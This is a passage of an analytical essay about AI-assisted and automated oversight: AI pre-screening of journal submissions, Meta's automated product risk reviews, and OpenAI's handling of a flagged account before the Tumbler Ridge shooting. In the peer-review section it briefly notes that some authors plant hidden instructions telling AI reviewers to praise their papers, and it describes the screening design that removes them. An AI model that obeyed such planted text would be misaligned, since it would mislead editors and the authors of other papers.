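The other 83% were not all evasions, since some flags may have been mistaken and some authors already had suitable safeguards. The study also could not count researchers who abandoned a project because of a flag. Even so, a flag is a weak check on authors who disagree with it if it isn't passed on when they submit the paper elsewhere.

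Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier flags, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the problem without seeing the old review. This would make the flag a record of dissent that remains after the decision and includes the authors' answer.

### Models that may pass a paper but not reject it

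Boos (2026), in *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, proposes that language models screen a journal's submissions before any person reads them. The models would score scientific merit, not ethics, but the proposal specifies in unusual detail which actions may follow from a score without human involvement.

Software first removes the authors' names and any hidden text, since some authors have planted instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the paper. Three models then each score the paper from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citations. They run on the journal's own computers to keep unpublished work private. If the twelve scores average at least 3.5 and no criterion averages below 2, the paper goes to three human reviewers and then to an editor, who decides. Otherwise it goes back to the authors with the models'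 comments. A paper containing an attempt to manipulate the models goes straight to the editor, whatever its scores.

Under the default policy, the models may pass a paper or send it back for revision, but they may not issue a final rejection. This limits the damage from their mistakes, because people can still reject a bad paper that the models passed, and a good paper that the models sent back is only delayed.

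Authors may instead agree in advance to let AI alone reject their paper. The system then rejects the paper if at least two of the three models score it below 3.5 on the same criterion. It applies this rule before checking whether the paper passes.

Suppose the models give a paper 3.4, 3.3 and 4.5 for statistical coherence and 4 for everything else. The average for statistical coherence is 11.2/3, or 3.73, and the average of all twelve scores is (11.2 + 36)/12, or 3.93. Under the default policy, the paper goes to human reviewers. Under the opt-in policy, it goes back to the author, because 3.4 and 3.3 are both below 3.5. The table compares this paper with three others.

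| Scores from the three models | Overall average | Default policy | Opt-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4, 3.3 and 4.5 on one criterion, 4 on the rest | 3.93 | Human review | AI rejection |
| 2, 2 and 2 on rigour, 4 on the rest | 3.50 | Human review | AI rejection |
| 3 on everything | 3.00 | Revision | AI rejection |
| 1 on everything from one model, 4 from the others | 3.00 | Revision | Revision |

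The last row shows why Boos requires two models to agree, since this prevents a single outlying model from rejecting a paper. But with four criteria, there are four chances for two models to agree on a low score. If each model had an independent 20% chance of marking a sound paper below 3.5 on any given criterion, the rule would reject 36% of sound papers. A 3 is also "borderline" in the rubric, so with whole-number scores, two borderline marks out of twelve could be enough to reject a paper.

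Boos states that every paper will eventually reach a person unless its author withdraws it, but the default policy has no rule that ensures this. A paper that averages 3.4 after every revision could go back indefinitely. If the author gives up, the models have in effect rejected the paper, even though they have no formal power to do so. A rule that sends a paper to the editor after a second failure would prevent this.

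When AI alone rejects a paper, the system logs the scores, the model versions and the models' justifications so that the journal can check such rejections in bulk for bias. The log contains no human dissent because no person took part in the decision. Boos thinks this privacy may be an advantage because rejection may hurt less when no colleague has witnessed it, though this hypothesis has not been tested.

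The opt-in policy may also conflict with guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which bars editors from using generative AI to make publication decisions. Boos argues that there was no editorial decision because the paper never entered the editorial process, but concedes that nobody has tested this reading. The reading is strained because the author sent the paper to a journal, and the journal's software turned it away based on its score against the journal's criteria, though the author's consent may make that fairer.

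### Hiding the score

The human reviewers in Boos's design know only that the paper passed, and never see the models' scores or comments. This is meant to prevent automation bias, in which reviewers defer to the software. Experimenters have tested a less strict approach, which asks people to form a view before they see the output.

They also cannot correct it or use a good point that a model raised. The protection doesn't extend to the editor, who sees the models' scores alongside the human reviews and makes the final decision. An editor with two lukewarm reviews and a model average of 4.6 may well rely on the 4.6.

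A journal could hide three models' opinions from a reviewer and still receive a fourth model's opinion under the reviewer's name, because reviewers may consult a model on their own. In 2026 ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. In Kim and colleagues' survey after the conference, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using one, and 36.5% of those allowed limited help reported at least one forbidden use.

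Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. That suggests the choice of policy hardly affects decisions. Because the rules were broken so often, the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the models themselves.

A conference can also show an AI's criticisms of a paper without a verdict. AAAI, another AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in its 2026 cycle. By Boos's account, these reviews contained no numeric score and no recommendation to accept or reject. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) concludes that AI reviews are feasible at that scale and can help authors and reviewers. Reviewers at AAAI could check a criticism against the paper, which is easier than checking a score of 3.4 given without reasons.

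### Whether the models can tell good papers from bad

Boos has not tried the design on real manuscripts and describes the thresholds as working values that a pilot would have to adjust. In the closest study that Boos cites, five open models sorted 200 transplantation papers into four bands of journal quality. The best setup got 35% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four equal bands. Boos takes this as a reason to keep people in charge of the final decision, and it is also a reason not to let such models reject papers.

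*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing three models' review scores for 50 ICLR submissions with the human reviewers' scores.

| Reviewer | Average score, accepted papers | Average score, rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 |
| Qwen3 | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama 4 | 8.00 | 8.03 |

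The two open models, Qwen3 and Llama 4, gave almost everything about an 8. If Boos's models behaved like this, nearly every paper would clear the threshold, and the screening would save the journal's reviewers almost no work. Using three models would not help if they all erred in the same direction.

These were machine-learning papers, and the researchers used a different scale and different prompts, so the result may not apply to a health journal. Newer open models may also do better. But the Qwen3 model in the test was much larger than the ones Boos suggests. GPT-5 separated the two groups about half as well as people did, but Boos's privacy rule excludes commercial models.

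### A score that did reject papers

NeurIPS has already rejected papers based on an AI-detection score. Its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, required authors to write the final text themselves and use AI only for light editing. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) explains how the chairs enforced this rule with Pangram, a program that estimates what share of a paper's passages came from AI.

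The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, with no ordinary right of appeal. They rejected 77 of these solely for a score of 0.9 or more, and the other 101 for a lower score combined with further evidence, such as a declaration that the authors had used no AI. Another 123 papers scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and their authors faced rejection unless they proved that they had complied, which they could do with a version history showing the text before and after they used AI.

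People supervised the detector by choosing its thresholds and testing it, but for the 77, the score was the only thing about the individual paper that counted. The 123 got a person's attention only if they supplied evidence. Otherwise, the score determined the outcome.

The chairs had some reason to trust the detector, because none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, reached a score of 0.5. Distinguishing permitted editing from forbidden writing is harder, and the chairs tested that on only ten text samples. The detector wrongly flagged none of the permitted uses, but zero errors in ten independent trials is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

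### Limiting what any one judgment can do

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose limits on both human reviewers and software. They point out that when a decision is due, nobody can yet verify many of the judgments in a review, such as whether the paper is important. Judgments about ethics are partly verifiable, since some problems are visible at once and others emerge only after publication. Better reviewers and models can't remove this uncertainty, so they would restrict a judgment's influence until someone else has checked it.

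They propose that whoever writes a critique should not also convert it into a score or recommendation. A second evaluator should check that the critique is supported by evidence, interprets the paper correctly and carries no more weight than the problem deserves. Authors and others should be able to challenge a judgment and get it reversed. If an unsupported judgment has influenced a decision, the record should keep both the judgment and its correction.

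In the version they tried, an AI writes one critique without a score, and people check it and rate the paper. Other people write ordinary critiques, and the AI looks for faults in each one and assigns it the rating that best fits its wording. A human chair receives all of this and decides.

The trial covered one paper, which ICLR had rejected in 2025, with four newly recruited supervisors, one chair and one model, ChatGPT-5.1. The original reviewers had given the paper scores of 3, 6, 6 and 8. The supervisors, who all read the same AI critique, gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critique may have anchored the supervisors' scores. All four supervisors found the task easier than ordinary reviewing, but two of them had not consulted the paper before rating it.

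The AI gave the original reviewers' critiques scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8, none lower than the reviewers had given. It gave its own critique an 8 and found no faults in it. The chair rejected the paper, as ICLR had. Nobody knows whether that was the right decision, so the match isn't evidence that the method works. Wang and colleagues claim only that the procedure can be carried out.

Their case for keeping corrections on the record is convincing, but their case for separating critique from score is weaker, because the separation moves authority from the reviewer to whoever assigns the score. The reviewer who originally gave a 3 may have considered one flaw fatal, while the model that scored the same critique a 6 may have treated that flaw as one weakness among several. Reviewers in this design submit no rating of their own, so the chair would see the model's 6 with the critique but not the reviewer's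 3.

The same problem could weaken ethical objections, which often come from a single reviewer with incomplete evidence. Wang and colleagues would give a disputed judgment less weight if nobody can resolve it. Under the existing ethics procedures, the committee instead responds to a thinly supported flag by questioning the paper's authors, which is better when they have the missing evidence.

The proposal would also cut the number of people who have to read each paper in full from four to two. Wang and colleagues compare four full human reviews with two full reviews plus two people checking an AI critique, which takes less work as long as checking is quicker than reviewing. If each full reader had a 25% chance of noticing an ethical problem, two readers would both miss it 56% of the time, compared with 32% for four, and the AI critique would have to make up the difference. In the trial, the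 paper was about tricking language models into giving harmful answers. The prompt covered clarity, soundness, novelty and relevance, but not ethics. The AI commented on the ethics anyway, and approved of how the authors had removed dangerous material before releasing their data.

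## Meta's automated risk reviews of new products

Until 2025, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviewed nearly every planned change. Now, unlike at a conference, where the reviewer who flags a paper did not write it, the people building a product fill in the form that largely determines whether anyone outside their team examines it for risk.

### The earlier reviews and the FTC's order

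Meta's reviewers used to ask whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. According to NPR's May 2025 report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, people did almost all of this work and had to approve a change before it could go out to users.

An older version of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, with figures to the end of 2023, describes how the privacy reviews worked. Experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed about a risk or a remedy, the dispute went to senior managers and ultimately to the CEO. A technical review then verified that the product did what the team had agreed to.

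The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had made part of this compulsory. Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled charges in 2012 that it had misled users about privacy. In 2019 the US government accused it of breaking that settlement, and it accepted stricter terms. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, and to record whether the review led to approval, conditional approval or rejection.

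If a product poses a material risk to users' information, the company must also write a statement of the risks and safeguards. The order puts anything directed to minors in this category. The statement must list any known safeguards the company did not adopt and explain why. This resembles a dissent record, although the company does not have to name whoever wanted the rejected safeguard.

The order does not require a person to carry out the review. Its review requirement concerns only users' information, so it doesn't cover Meta's reviews for harmful content.

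### The "instant decision"

NPR reported, citing internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself would have to verify that it had met the requirements. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions for the European Union.

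People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those on which the product team wanted more feedback. But according to a slide describing the process, human review would no longer be the default, and product teams would make the decision.

Meta told NPR it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle "novel and complex issues". It also said it was auditing the automated decisions on projects that no person had assessed.

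Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, went further in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He accused NPR of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". According to Sherman, staff identify the parts of their past decisions that need no "nuanced discussion" and write them down as rules, which software then applies. His example was a set of rules on deleting data, which software would apply to a new product before a final human review. A person handles any issue that the automated review flags and anything the rules don't cover.

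Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so he disagrees with NPR mostly about who decides. Someone who writes a rule about deleting data has made a decision about risk, but not about a particular app that another team launches a year later. The software makes that decision when it finds that the rule applies and that nothing else about the app needs attention. Sherman's example ends with a human review, but Meta acknowledged to NPR that some projects have none. The software decides on those projects by default, because the team can launch once it has met the listed requirements.

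### Objections from former staff and EPIC

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected that launching faster, with less opposition, would create more risk. Another former employee called the change almost "self-defeating", because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems that the company should have taken more seriously.

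Krieger also thought automation could streamline the reviews if Meta didn't push it too far. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said that a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, with people checking its work.

EPIC, an American privacy advocacy group, objected to automating the reviews at all. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, argue that AI can only repeat patterns from its training, so a model trained on Meta's past approvals would approve similar products again and fail to recognise new risks. They add that risk depends on who will use a product and in what social setting. In their view, Facebook should have assessed the discriminatory effect of a tool that let housing advertisers choose which racial groups to target before releasing it.

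Their claim about new risks is too sweeping. A language model can suggest ways to misuse a feature it has never encountered if someone describes the feature accurately. Sherman also described software that applies written rules, which is different from a model that imitates old verdicts. The worry about past approvals is harder to dismiss. According to the current version of Meta's *Privacy progress update*, senior experts make the critical decisions on new products that the existing rules may not cover, and Meta then turns those decisions into rules. If the experts are too lenient in one decision, the software will repeat that mistake in every similar case.

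One of EPIC's examples also counts against the old system of human review. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved an internal policy document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

### What happened after 2025

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Most of the affected employees reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). "Integrity" is Meta's term for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for Meta's products, told staff that replacing manual reviews with a more automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes".

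Radical Compliance's blog post *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions against blaming AI for the cuts. Protti's memo referred to automation in general, and Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The affected teams seem to have been the ones responsible for complying with the company's $5 billion FTC settlement. NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026) reported that Meta began laying off about 8,000 more people in May 2026, but that company-wide total does not show how many of them reviewed risks.

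Meta reviewed an average of 1,200 products, features and data practices a month according to the older account, and 1,400 according to a January post by Meta (2025). The average has since risen to 1,800, though this figure may include kinds of review that the earlier ones left out. If software handled 90% of these reviews, about 1,620 a month would go ahead without a human assessment.

Protti (2026) gives the fullest official account of the new system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. The software fills in parts of the intake forms, finds the relevant legal requirements, and scans product proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". He writes that in most cases AI does "a first pass", while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact problems.

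He does not say whether the experts check every first pass or only some. If they check every one, a person still looks at each project, which would be a much stronger safeguard than the process NPR described. Meta's current *Privacy progress update* no longer mentions a team of experts for each project, or how a disagreement could reach the CEO.

### When the team under review supplies the answers

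Meta's questionnaire relies on a project's own team to report risks, whereas the ride-hailing company learned about its drowsy driver from a passenger. A project can go to a human reviewer because the team asks for a review, because the risk is new, or because the software flags a problem, and all three depend at least partly on what the team has noticed and reported. Reviewers in the old system presumably relied on the team's description too, but they could ask another question if an answer was vague.

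A team could answer honestly and still leave out the main risk. Suppose engineers add a location feature for all Instagram users. They could truthfully say that it isn't directed to minors without considering what a stranger could learn from it about a 14-year-old.

Engineers can also be wrong about their own product. Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, an app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. But from June 2018 to July 2019, a coding error on Android phones let some children join group chats with unapproved contacts, according to the FTC's 2023 *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. If the team had answered a questionnaire about whether this was possible, they would probably have said no and believed it.

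A team that recognizes a risk may still have too little reason to request a human review. Suppose a review costs $5,000, mostly by delaying the launch, and has a 50% chance of preventing a serious harm that would cost $1 million. Under the ride-hailing company's formula, the review is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 5,000/(0.5 × 1,000,000), or 1%. But if the team bears the whole cost of the review and only a tenth of the cost of the harm, its threshold is 5,000/(0.5 × 100,000), or 10%. A team that honestly estimated the risk at 4% would gain nothing by requesting a review, even though the review would be worthwhile for the company as a whole.

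Meta could narrow this gap by making teams bear more of the consequences. Its current *Privacy progress update* describes privacy as "a core component of performance evaluation" for engineering teams, which partly addresses Krieger's concern. How much this helps depends on how Meta treats a team that delays a launch to ask for a review.

Meta's assurance that it automates only low-risk decisions doesn't solve the problem, because something must first establish that a project is low-risk. If the questionnaire does this, a missing answer can make a dangerous project look safe and keep it away from people who might have noticed the danger. Software limited to "low-risk" decisions can still handle sensitive subjects. Sherman listed youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process.

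Risks can also build up across projects. One team might suggest new contacts to teenagers, and another might show those contacts when a teenager is online. Each change could pass as low-risk on its own, even if together they made it easier for adults to approach children.

The scans that Protti describes are an improvement because they can trigger a review without relying on the team's answers. A scan might have caught the Messenger Kids error, which was in the code, but it would be less likely to reveal a social risk in a feature that works as its engineers intended. The pre-filled forms could help a team that would otherwise forget something, but a team in a hurry may accept a wrong answer that the software filled in. The software would then base part of its assessment on its own mistake.

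### How to find out what the questionnaire misses

Meta said in 2025 that it audits automated decisions. If the auditors check only whether the software applied the rules correctly to the team's answers, they will find nothing wrong with a case like Messenger Kids. To catch such cases, they would need to take a random sample of launched products, examine each one without seeing the original form, and answer the questionnaire themselves. If an auditor's answer would have sent the project to a human reviewer and the team's answer did not, that suggests a false negative.

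Meta could also test the software on old proposals. Meta has years of projects that human reviewers rejected or approved only with changes, so it could measure how many of these the software would flag. The results would be weak evidence of how the software handles new kinds of product, but they would show whether it detects the problems that Meta's staff used to catch.

The audit trail could help too, if it kept every version of a team's answers. A team that changes an answer after a flag and then gets an instant decision may have corrected a mistake or learned what not to write, so a high rate of such changes would justify a closer look. Meta could also compare how often serious problems emerge after launch in projects with and without human review, adjusting for the greater risk of the projects that people review.

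Meta does not appear to have published any of this. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but gives no error rates, audit results or count of how often experts overrode the software. The monthly totals show how many reviews Meta does, but not how many risks those reviews miss.

In 2023, the FTC proposed an order that would require Meta to produce some of the missing evidence. Meta would have to list every product change other than routine code fixes, state whether each one had a privacy review, and explain why or why not. For products with material risks, it would have to test the safeguards within 60 days of launch. It would also have to assess each feature on its own and as part of the wider product, which might catch risks that build up across projects.

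The draft is not in force. The FTC rejected several of Meta's objections in January 2025 (Ferguson, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In April 2026, Meta was still asking a federal court to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

Under the 2020 order, an independent assessor already examines Meta's privacy programme every two years and receives a list of all its privacy decisions every quarter. The first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021, when people still did the reviews, and concluded that the programme needed "substantial additional work". The FTC released a version with the findings about privacy review redacted, so the public can't use them as a baseline for the automated system.

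The order forbids the assessor from relying primarily on assertions by Meta's management. An assessor who was equally cautious about product teams' questionnaires could pick launches from the quarterly list and examine the products directly. That would test the teams' answers about privacy, but the order gives the assessor no such role in Meta's reviews for violent content or falsehoods.

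## OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, software at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, flagged an account for violent content. Staff read the conversations, and some of them reportedly wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia.

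### From the flag to the attack

After the attack, OpenAI said it had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and had considered referring it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force (AP, 2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI shut the account down for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

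The user also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed this account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school and injured about two dozen other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the RCMP once it learned of the attack.

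### Who made the decision

O'Leary does not say in the letter who at OpenAI decided against a referral, or whether anyone objected. The Wall Street Journal's account of the internal debate, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Survivors, victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, Sharma (2026) counted 38 cases in one federal court in California by late September. No court has tested the plaintiffs' claims about who overruled whom.

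| | OpenAI has confirmed | The Wall Street Journal reported | Lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Automated detection in June 2025 | The user described gun violence over several days | The system flagged "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Review | Reviewers considered a referral | About a dozen staff debated, and some urged leaders to alert police | Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral |
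| Decision | A ban and no referral | Leaders decided not to contact police | Executives overruled the investigators |
| Reason | The case did not meet the referral threshold | A spokeswoman gave the same reason | Executives were protecting OpenAI's image and valuation |

Retellings of the Journal's story differ on who decided not to alert the police. The Journal reported that some staff urged leaders to alert them and the leaders decided not to. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen staff debated the question and decided against a report themselves, in which case leaders did not overrule anyone.

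The lawsuits have not always blamed the same people. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes thirty complaints filed on 2 September. They blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, and allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision. At least one makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

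British Columbia blames Altman and other leaders in a complaint filed later that month. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province bases this claim on the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its complaint adds no independent evidence. An amended complaint of 8 December alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

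OpenAI denies much of this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved or that the investigators report to him. Kwon said that he oversees both the investigators and the legal department, and that political and public-relations considerations play no part in these decisions. In an early December motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI said that Altman was not involved either, and that it had not been protecting its valuation, its image or a stock-market listing.

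These denials concern particular people and motives, and leave open whether the investigators recommended a referral. If they did, someone with authority rejected the recommendation, and OpenAI does not appear to have said who.

### Two thresholds

Software found that the account met the trigger for review. Before OpenAI would call the police, people also had to judge that the case met an action threshold, the level of risk at which an organisation takes a particular step. According to AP, OpenAI required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that the account did not meet that threshold.

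It makes sense to require stronger evidence for a police referral than for a review. A referral can do a lot of harm to a harmless person, whereas the ride-hailing company's review cost $50 and did no harm to a driver who turned out to be safe.

The scorer correctly flagged the account in June 2025, and the reported debate among a dozen staff does not sound like rubber-stamping. A more accurate scorer would not have changed the outcome, which depended on the second threshold and how OpenAI applied it.

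When a case fell between the two thresholds, OpenAI banned the account. A ban stops someone from using the account, but it does not alert anyone who could check on them. It can also make the person harder to track, since a banned user who returns undetected looks like a new customer with no history.

The referral threshold combined two conditions. "Credible" concerns how likely an attack is, and "imminent" concerns how soon it would come. If a reviewer had put the chance of an attack within a year at an alarming 5%, spread evenly over the 52 weeks, the chance in any one week would still be only about 0.1%, which few people would call imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen its date might have concluded in June that the case did not qualify.

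OpenAI has since accepted, in O'Leary's letter, that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. A reviewer who waits for all three will miss people who have made a plan but have no reason to explain it to a chatbot.

### How sure a company should be before it calls the police

OpenAI defends a high threshold for alerting police by arguing that broader alerts could cause unintended harm (The Standard, 2026). In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) argues that too low a standard could expose users to police investigations "or worse" over what they write in private, and would give companies a reason to watch everyone more closely. Geist adds that the same reporting duty would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online.

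Many users share the concern about privacy. When OpenAI disclosed in an August 2025 post that it might report threatening conversations to the police, Al-Sibai described people as "incensed". In the same post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

With a low threshold for reporting accounts to the police, false reports would greatly outnumber true ones. Suppose 10,000 accounts a year contain writing that alarms a reviewer, and ten of their owners will attack somebody. If the company reports all of them and the police stop half of the attacks, it prevents five attacks and sends the police after 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. That is about 2,000 mistaken reports for each attack prevented. Some of those people would be writing crime fiction. Others would be ill,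 and a visit from armed officers could be dangerous for them.

The harm from 2,000 mistaken reports would depend on what the police do with them. Checking a name against existing files does the person little harm, but an arrest can do a great deal. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, recounts a case in Brazil that OpenAI links to as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

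The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. The referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages. If so, investigators could not see the chatbot's replies, which might have changed how they understood his messages.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued for a lower reporting threshold after meeting OpenAI's leaders in February. He said Canadians expect companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

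The strongest reason to lower the threshold for alerting police is that they may know things the company doesn't. AP reports that the attacker had a history of mental-health contacts with the police. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* (2026). OpenAI's reviewers were judging the conversations largely in isolation from other evidence. An officer who could compare them with the police file might have reached a different view, even if neither was alarming enough alone.

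This is a reason to set a lower threshold for sharing information with police than for police action. The lower threshold works only if police respond to a weak report by checking their files, not by forcing entry. Nobody knows whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

Geist accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but would judge the company on its process and whether staff followed it. That is fairer than judging it on the outcome, because the public knows about this account but not about similar ones whose owners did nothing. But staff can follow a bad rule, so someone also has to assess the rule. Geist would start by making companies publish their standards and the number of referrals they make each year. If those standards proved too strict, he would have the government write uniform ones.

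Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants outside authority over the companies. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the safety systems. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms.

American courts may set a standard first. The province's complaint relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California judgment about a psychotherapist's duty to warn. OpenAI says it has no such duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which quotes the company describing a therapist's patient who threatens "a readily identifiable person". The company says that more than 10,000 messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff. The hearing on the motion to dismiss is due on 11 February 2027.

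The province also argues that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If courts accepted that claim without imposing a wider duty, a company that never read its users' conversations might be safer from lawsuits than one that read them and hesitated. A law that applied to every chatbot company could remove that advantage.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says it has made its referral criteria more flexible, so it can now refer a user who has not spelled out a target, means and timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

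The published policy has also become firmer. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer imminent threats to law enforcement. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* said "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The policy still uses the word "imminent", so much depends on how reviewers interpret it.

O'Leary wrote in a letter on 26 February that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months ago", which would be before the attack. If the new criteria were already in use before the attack, OpenAI had a rule that might have led it to report the user, but nobody had checked the closed file against it. The letter does not mention any review of old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on 5 March that Solomon wanted OpenAI to reassess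 everything it had flagged in the past year.

A full reassessment would take a lot of work, but OpenAI could start with cases that narrowly missed the old threshold. Banks similarly test transactions that fall just below their alert thresholds.

In April, Altman wrote in a letter to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

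OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detect banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, the company has since July alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. This gives it a step between a silent ban and a call to the police, but only for families with linked accounts.

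On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. Without a baseline, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the number reflects a lower threshold for referral, better detection, more users or more threats.

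OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, so the June 2025 decision falls outside it. The company has not said which figures it will publish. The number of referrals would be more informative alongside the number of accounts that reviewers examined and what the police found. To show how often managers overrule reviewers, OpenAI would also have to report how many referrals staff recommended and managers declined.

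### The review team's workload

OpenAI described its reviewers as "a small team" in an August 2025 post. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" facing millions of messages that "cannot keep up". Kwon told Bond that staff come to work knowing they may face "a decision that they'll think about for the rest of their lives".

Workload probably doesn't explain the June decision, since about a dozen people reportedly had time to debate it. It matters more for the reforms, because a reviewer can check quickly whether a user has named a target but needs longer to judge whether someone who hasn't is dangerous. If OpenAI also lowers the thresholds in its software, each reviewer will have more of these slower cases. The extra cases could make reviewers less reliable on every case, as in the model of reviewer capacity discussed earlier.

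### What a written dissent would have needed

No record of dissent from June 2025 is publicly known. The Journal's sources say that some staff urged leaders to act, and the lawsuits allege a formal recommendation, but neither the recommendation nor a manager's written reply has become public.

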